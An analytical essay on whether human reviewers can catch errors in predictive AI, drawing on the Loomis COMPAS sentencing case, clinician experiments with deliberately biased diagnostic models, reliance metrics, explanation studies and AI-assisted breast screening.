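In 2013, a Wisconsin court convicted Eric Loomis of trying to flee a traffic officer and of driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, in connection with a drive-by shooting. The judge cited his COMPAS scores in sentencing him to six years in prison and five of extended supervision. The company that makes COMPAS keeps its formula secret. Loomis argued that he could not check the scores' accuracy, that using them denied him an individualised sentence, and that they were improperly based in part on his sex.

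The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. For the court, it was enough that outside studies had verified the tool's statistical accuracy and that Loomis could see his own answers and scores. It also accepted the use of sex, reasoning that men reoffend more often on average and that a tool that ignored this would misclassify both men and women. But it required a written warning about the tool's shortcomings, said that a score must not be the determining factor in a sentence, and expected judges to disregard scores that did not fit the other evidence.

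The court thus relied on judges to make up for doubts about the tool, but there is a strong argument that this safeguard comes too late. If COMPAS predicts better than judges do, their corrections will usually make the predictions worse, and if it predicts less well, they should not use it. According to this argument, the important work is to vet the tool before it reaches a courtroom.

The intensive-care example shows that the first half of this dilemma does not always hold. The doctor who combined $R$ with a more accurate model did better than either alone. But she knew how accurate each was, what the model had left out and how bad each error would be. A sentencing judge who is given a score from a secret formula knows much less. If the score already reflects the defendant's criminal record and she adds more time because of that record, she counts it twice without realising it.

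Discretion is an even worse remedy when a tool uses facts that should not count. COMPAS questionnaires include questions about defendants' usual grades at school and how hard it is for them to find a job above the minimum wage. The fullest assessment also covers whether their parents separated. If it is unfair to imprison someone for longer because his parents divorced, a judge who gives the score half its usual weight leaves half of the unfairness. She can't remove the rest because she doesn't know how much the divorce contributed to the score. Someone has to find out beforehand by changing one answer at a time and seeing how the score changes. This test requires access to the tool but not to its code.

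Some forensic tools don't need this kind of vetting. In *Commonwealth v. Foley*, a murder case, an American appeals court allowed evidence from TrueAllele, a proprietary program that analyses mixed DNA samples. The court held that scientists can validate such a program without seeing its source code. A DNA match isn't a prediction of how the defendant will behave, so the objection about his parents' divorce doesn't apply. We need to know how often the program is wrong and whether its errors fall more heavily on some people than others, and a thorough statistical test can measure both.

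A defender of the *Loomis* decision can reply that Wisconsin judges were already allowed to consider a defendant's education and background, so removing COMPAS would not stop them from doing so. That is true, but it is as much an objection to the older practice as to the tool. A better reply is that vetting can't anticipate everything. Policing may change after a tool is approved, or a defendant may have become too ill to commit another crime. Even a tool that has passed every test therefore needs supervision by someone who can notice such things and set the score aside.

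European law gives some support to both explanation and oversight. According to Vredenburgh, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 arguably establishes a right to explanation. The scope of that right is open to interpretation. Buijsman cites the EU's AI Act as a law that requires human oversight of high-risk systems. He notes that the most visible form of oversight is to treat the model's output as advice and leave the final decision to a person. That person can correct the model's errors only if they have evidence the model lacks or some other way of telling when it is wrong.

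## Whether human reviewers catch proxy errors

A hospital that can't rule out proxy errors in its model may rely on its doctors to notice them. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this safeguard in a 2023 study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They built models to follow proxies, gave clinicians the models' advice, and showed about half of the clinicians which parts of the X-ray each model had used.

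### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

The experiment involved 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states. Each assessed nine patients with acute respiratory failure from their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet. For each patient, they judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. They assessed two patients without help, six with a model's estimates, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

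Three of the six sets of estimates came from a standard model and three from a biased one. The trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models, of which each clinician saw only one. The first always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. The second did the same for heart failure in patients with a body-mass index of 30 or more, and the third for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Unlike age and weight, which might be weak evidence of illness, the filter is not evidence of it.

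The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heatmap with each estimate and 231 to see the estimates alone. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features outside the lungs, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

Without AI, clinicians made about 73 per cent of their assessments correctly. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed illnesses the patients didn't have, which is the mistake the biased models were built to make.

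Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered the heatmaps obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the biased models. But a heatmap shows only which pixels were important to the model's estimate. To catch the error, a clinician has to notice that the highlighted area is bone, conclude that the estimate has little to do with the lungs, and then make the diagnosis unaided. She might also reasonably suspect that the heatmap is wrong and the estimate is sound, because post hoc explanations can misdescribe a model.

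These results don't imply that a hospital should do without the model. Suppose the model goes wrong in this way for a share $b$ of patients. Without heatmaps, it still improves clinicians' overall accuracy if

$$2.9\,(1-b) > 11.3\,b,$$

which holds when $b$ is below about 20 per cent. With heatmaps, the limit is about 33 per cent. Many proxies fail less often than that, so average accuracy could rise even if reviewers caught few of the failures. The harm would then fall on the patients whom the proxy misjudges, such as people over 80 who don't have pneumonia.

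The experiment was an online survey of relatively young clinicians, and specialists might have understood the heatmaps better. Jabbour's clinicians also had AI advice for only six of their nine patients, which may have affected how readily they followed it. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw a risk score only for defendants with even case numbers. A judge who sees scores for half of her cases may ignore them in order to treat everyone consistently, then rely on them once every case has one. If Raji and Liu are right, clinicians might follow a biased model even more readily in a hospital that uses it for everyone, although treating real patients might make them more careful.

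### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Accepting the biased models' estimates is over-reliance. The opposite failure, under-reliance, is rejecting advice that would have corrected one's mistake. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces two measures that Max Schemmer and colleagues devised to measure these failures separately. People answer a question, see the AI's answer, and then answer again. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people end up right when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people stay right when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

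If there are only two possible answers and people keep any answer that the AI confirms, their final accuracy is

$$b + u\cdot\text{RAIR} + v\cdot\text{RSR},$$

where $b$ is now the share of cases in which both are right at first, $u$ the share in which only the AI is right, and $v$ the share in which only the person is right. Suppose a doctor is right 70 per cent of the time and a model 80 per cent, with independent errors. Then $b$ is 0.56, $u$ is 0.24 and $v$ is 0.14. If she rejects one good correction in ten, she has to resist at least 17 per cent of the model's bad advice to do as well as the model alone. If she rejects three in ten, she has to resist 51 per cent.

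Early experiments often found that people relied too little on AI. Buijsman describes one from 2023 in which Schemmer and colleagues paid people to identify fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 86 per cent of the time. People without it scored 55.5 per cent, and people with it scored 53.9. When people disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. People with the AI should have scored about 64 per cent if their errors were independent of the AI's and they switched equally often whether it was right or wrong. Perhaps the AI was less accurate on the reviews they saw, or perhaps they switched mostly when it was wrong. Still, most people trusted their own answers over those of an AI that was generally much better at the task.

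In a 2019 experiment that Buijsman also cites, people agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate. Feedback on the model's actual performance affected agreement somewhat more than the stated accuracy did. But someone who trusts a model to the right degree overall can still follow it in the wrong cases.

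False alarms can lead people to distrust good advice too. In *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, clinicians discuss a tool that identifies patients whose hearts may be pumping weakly. One clinician received alerts about patients already known to have heart disease, and after the first couple "started almost disregarding" the alerts. Ignoring those alerts was sensible, but a habit of ignoring alerts would make the tool useless for patients with undiagnosed heart disease.

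### Why reviewers stop checking

A more accurate model gives its users less reason to check it. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) develops a formal model of this problem and tests it on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 CVs. The recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, according to a description quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). The CVs drew on an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could compare the recruiters' judgements with real scores.

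According to Buijsman, recruiters whose AI was right 85 per cent of the time did worse than those whose AI was right 75 per cent of the time. The recruiters with the more accurate AI spent less time on the task and clicked on less of the material. A summary by D3, a Harvard research institute, adds that recruiters with the less accurate AI were less likely to automatically choose the candidate it recommended. Experience helped recruiters who had the less accurate AI but hurt those who had the more accurate one.

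Checking recommendations is often worthwhile when a quarter of them are wrong, but when only one in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer may check for days without finding an error. If the same thing happens with medical models, the errors of a highly reliable proxy will be among the hardest to catch, because reviewers will have had so little reason to look for them.

Warning people about this may not be enough. In a 2023 study of 758 management consultants, those who used GPT-4 for a business problem that required information it lacked gave answers 23 per cent worse than those of unaided colleagues. The loss was 29 per cent for consultants who had received brief training in using GPT-4 and 16 per cent for those who hadn't. Newer models might solve that problem, but the result suggests that training people to use a system can make them trust it more without helping them recognise its mistakes.

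A reviewer may also notice an error and leave it alone. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, analyse a judge who expects more blame for a bad outcome if she overruled an algorithm. Let $c_1$ be the cost of jailing a harmless defendant, $c_2$ the cost of releasing one who then commits a crime or fails to appear, and $\Delta$ the extra cost to the judge if she released him against the algorithm's advice. When the algorithm recommends jail, she releases him only if she puts his risk at or below

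$$\frac{c_1}{c_1+c_2+\Delta}.$$

If $c_1$ is 1 and $c_2$ is 3, a judge who doesn't fear extra blame releases defendants with a risk of up to 25 per cent. If $\Delta$ is 2, the limit falls to about 17 per cent. Even after taking the algorithm's advice into account, she then jails people with risks between 17 and 25 per cent, whom she would release if only the costs to society mattered.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should sometimes withhold its recommendation when it is uncertain, so that the judge can use her own information without worrying about overruling it. This would help with borderline cases, but it would do little when a model is highly confident in a prediction based on a proxy, because the model would still issue a recommendation.

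### What explanations change

Explanations are supposed to help reviewers by showing why a model gave its output. Buijsman cites several experiments in which showing people the most influential features, or what would have changed the output, did little or nothing to help them use the AI better and did not help them predict what it would do with new cases. Buijsman infers that these explanations did not make the systems understandable, so the experiments provide little evidence about what real understanding would achieve. He also cites studies in which explanations designed for a particular task made the AI's answers easier to check and reduced over-reliance.

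A model's predictions can improve people's decisions without an explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent without AI and 87.7 per cent with a model's predictions. With saliency maps added, it was 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant further improvement. These averages don't show what the surgeons did when the model was wrong.

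Studies that count right and wrong advice separately are more informative. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI that combined several kinds of data. With written explanations, the share of cases in which people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice rose by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave a separate one for each kind of data. But people rejected wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

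An explanation can produce this pattern just by making people follow an AI more often. If the AI is right in 80 per cent of cases and explanations make people 5 points more likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong, appropriate reliance rises by $0.8\times5-0.2\times5$, or 3 points, even though nobody has become better at spotting errors.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on language models, describes similar findings. In one large experiment, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Over-reliance was lower when answers cited sources or when the explanations of wrong answers contained inconsistencies. In another study, three measures meant to improve reliance reduced over-reliance in some conditions but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. In some conditions, people became more confident after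 a poor decision.

Whether people look at the evidence behind an answer may matter more. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the AI's explanations tended to report relying on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less. These are correlations, and people who already distrust an AI may be more likely to check the evidence.

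Lim and colleagues hope that explanations can help more than they did in these experiments. They imagine a doctor who prefers one treatment and consults a transparent model that recommends another. She sees that the recommendation depends partly on the patient's ethnicity, looks into it, and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. This critical engagement, as they call it, requires an accurate account of what the model used and time to investigate. Jabbour's heatmaps correctly pointed to irrelevant parts of the X-ray, but they did not show that the model was estimating age. Telling reviewers this in words might have worked better, but someone would first have had to discover what the model was doing.

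### Moral advice with good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

Language models can state their reasons, which should make bad reasons easier to recognise. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) tested whether people who change their moral views after a model's advice respond to its reasons. In one dilemma, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then learns he could get $300 online. British participants marked what he should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

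In the first of three studies, 189 people received advice written by GPT-4o and were told it came from either ChatGPT or a human with a doctorate in philosophy. Selfish advice led to more selfish answers than altruistic advice did. The supposed author made no significant difference, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

In the second study, 490 people first asked a model called AdviceAI about other problems. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless answers, such as telling someone with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions. People rated this version far lower than the good one, but its advice on the dilemma changed their answers about as much.

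The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons AdviceAI gave for its advice. AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option, and it gave plausible reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. Advice without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, and advice with plausible reasons had no significantly greater effect. Advice with absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points away from the selfish option.

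Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation if the advice seems good enough. Some participants may instead have reconsidered for themselves the main reason to break the promise, the $300 offer, because the advice without reasons restated the case to match the length of the other versions. But this doesn't explain why a record of useless advice made so little difference. A good track record is what would justify deferring to a model, and these participants seem to have given the record almost no weight.

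They did reject absurd advice, unlike most of the clinicians who saw heatmaps highlighting bone. Nonsense in plain English is probably easier to recognise than a misplaced patch of colour on an X-ray. But a language model that relies on a proxy will usually give plausible reasons, like those that people in the third study accepted.

### When experts know something the models don't

Reviewers can improve on a model if they have information that it lacks or fails to use. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, offer a method for finding the cases in which they do. The method looks for groups of cases that all the available models treat as nearly alike. A group $S$ is $\alpha$-indistinguishable if, for every model $f$ under consideration,

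$$\big|\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(X),Y \mid X\in S\big)\big|\le\alpha,$$

where $X$ stands for the features, $f(X)$ for the model's prediction and $Y$ for the outcome. When $\alpha$ is small, the models' predictions reveal almost nothing about which members of the group have the disease. If an expert's judgements still vary with the outcome within the group, she is adding information.

Alur and colleagues applied the method to eight leading models that detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Three radiologists did about as well as the models overall on 500 chest X-rays. All eight models gave a positive result for 148 of those X-rays. The table shows the results for that group, with counts calculated from the rates Alur and colleagues report.

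| Who judged | Correctly found atelectasis (of 106) | Correctly ruled it out (of 42) | Total correct (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Letting a radiologist overrule the models would hardly have reduced the number of errors, and in one case would have increased it. But the radiologists' opinions were informative. In this group, 72 per cent of patients had atelectasis. The rate was 79 per cent among patients the first radiologist diagnosed with it and 49 per cent among the rest. A hospital could use that difference to decide whom to scan again.

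Alur and colleagues therefore fit a formula within each group that converts the expert's judgement into a probability, rather than letting her judgement replace the model. They prove that this lowers the average squared error, relative to any of the models, by at least four times the squared covariance between her judgement and the outcome, apart from a small allowance for $\alpha$. For the first radiologist, the error in this group would be about 0.187, compared with 0.203 if every patient received the same estimate of 72 per cent.

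The three radiologists saw only the X-rays, so a doctor who has examined the patient might add more. However, the "correct" diagnosis was the majority opinion of five other radiologists, so some of what the three appeared to know may have been habits that radiologists share.

An expert can add information even if she is less accurate than the model. In a second test, people looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape room and guessed whether each group had succeeded. The most successful set of participants was right 67.3 per cent of the time, while an algorithm was right 72.2 per cent of the time. But people's guesses helped predict success among groups that the algorithm had scored similarly.

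This method could expose a proxy that several models share. If they all detect collapsed lungs by the chest tube, they will give similar predictions for patients with tubes, while a radiologist who can see which lungs have re-expanded will distinguish between those patients. But the hospital needs reliable outcome data for enough of them, and Alur and colleagues assume that the population stays the same. If a proxy started to fail only after a distribution shift, the hospital would not notice until it had collected new outcomes.

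A simpler arrangement is for the model to read every case first and pass on only those it is uncertain about. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested this on X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. The model was more accurate on easier X-rays and physicians on harder ones, and the combination did better than either alone. But a model may stay confident after its proxy has stopped working, and the physician would then never see the case.

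### Giving the model a different job

Buijsman concludes that people should seldom be asked to check an AI's answer to the question they have to decide. Three existing systems avoid this. A sepsis tool suggests possible diagnoses and further tests instead of estimating whether the patient has sepsis, so the doctor can use the test results to explain her diagnosis. A health insurer lets an AI approve some claims and has employees assess the rest without AI assistance. In a 2023 study of Swedish breast screening, Karin Dembrower and colleagues replaced one of the usual two radiologists with an AI. The radiologist and the AI read each mammogram independently, and if either flagged possible cancer, the woman had further tests.

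The Swedish study is also good evidence that an opaque model can improve medical care. It took place in a real screening programme, and Buijsman reports that using the AI greatly reduced the radiologists' work and increased the share of cancers detected. No one needed to understand which features the AI used. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not necessarily save more lives, but it is much closer to what patients care about than a test score is.

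The radiologist in this arrangement can't defer to the AI or wrongly reject its advice, because a fixed rule combines their judgements. The AI's false alarms can send women for needless tests, but the tests can then clear them. This is an advantage over Jabbour's experiment, where the model's mistake carried over into the clinician's own diagnosis.

Missed cancers are harder to deal with. Suppose that two radiologists each miss 20 per cent of cancers independently, so that together they miss 4 per cent. The AI misses 5 per cent of cancers in most women, but 80 per cent in a small group whose mammograms lack the proxy it relies on. If the AI replaces one of the radiologists, the share missed falls to 1 per cent for most women but rises to 16 per cent for the small group. If that group accounts for one cancer in twenty, the share missed across the whole programme falls from 4 per cent to less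 than 2 per cent, even though cancers in the small group are four times as likely to be missed as before.

The other two systems have the same weakness as a model that selects patients for a second examination. People can explain their own decisions, but not what the AI left out. The sepsis tool may never suggest the test that would have revealed the illness, and the insurer's AI may rarely approve claims from one district automatically, so claimants there wait longer for their money.

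Buijsman mentions that the insurer regularly checks a sample of the claims its AI has approved. A screening programme could similarly send a random sample of mammograms to a second radiologist. The sample would have to be large, because cancer is rare among women who attend screening, and larger still to reveal a problem in a small group.
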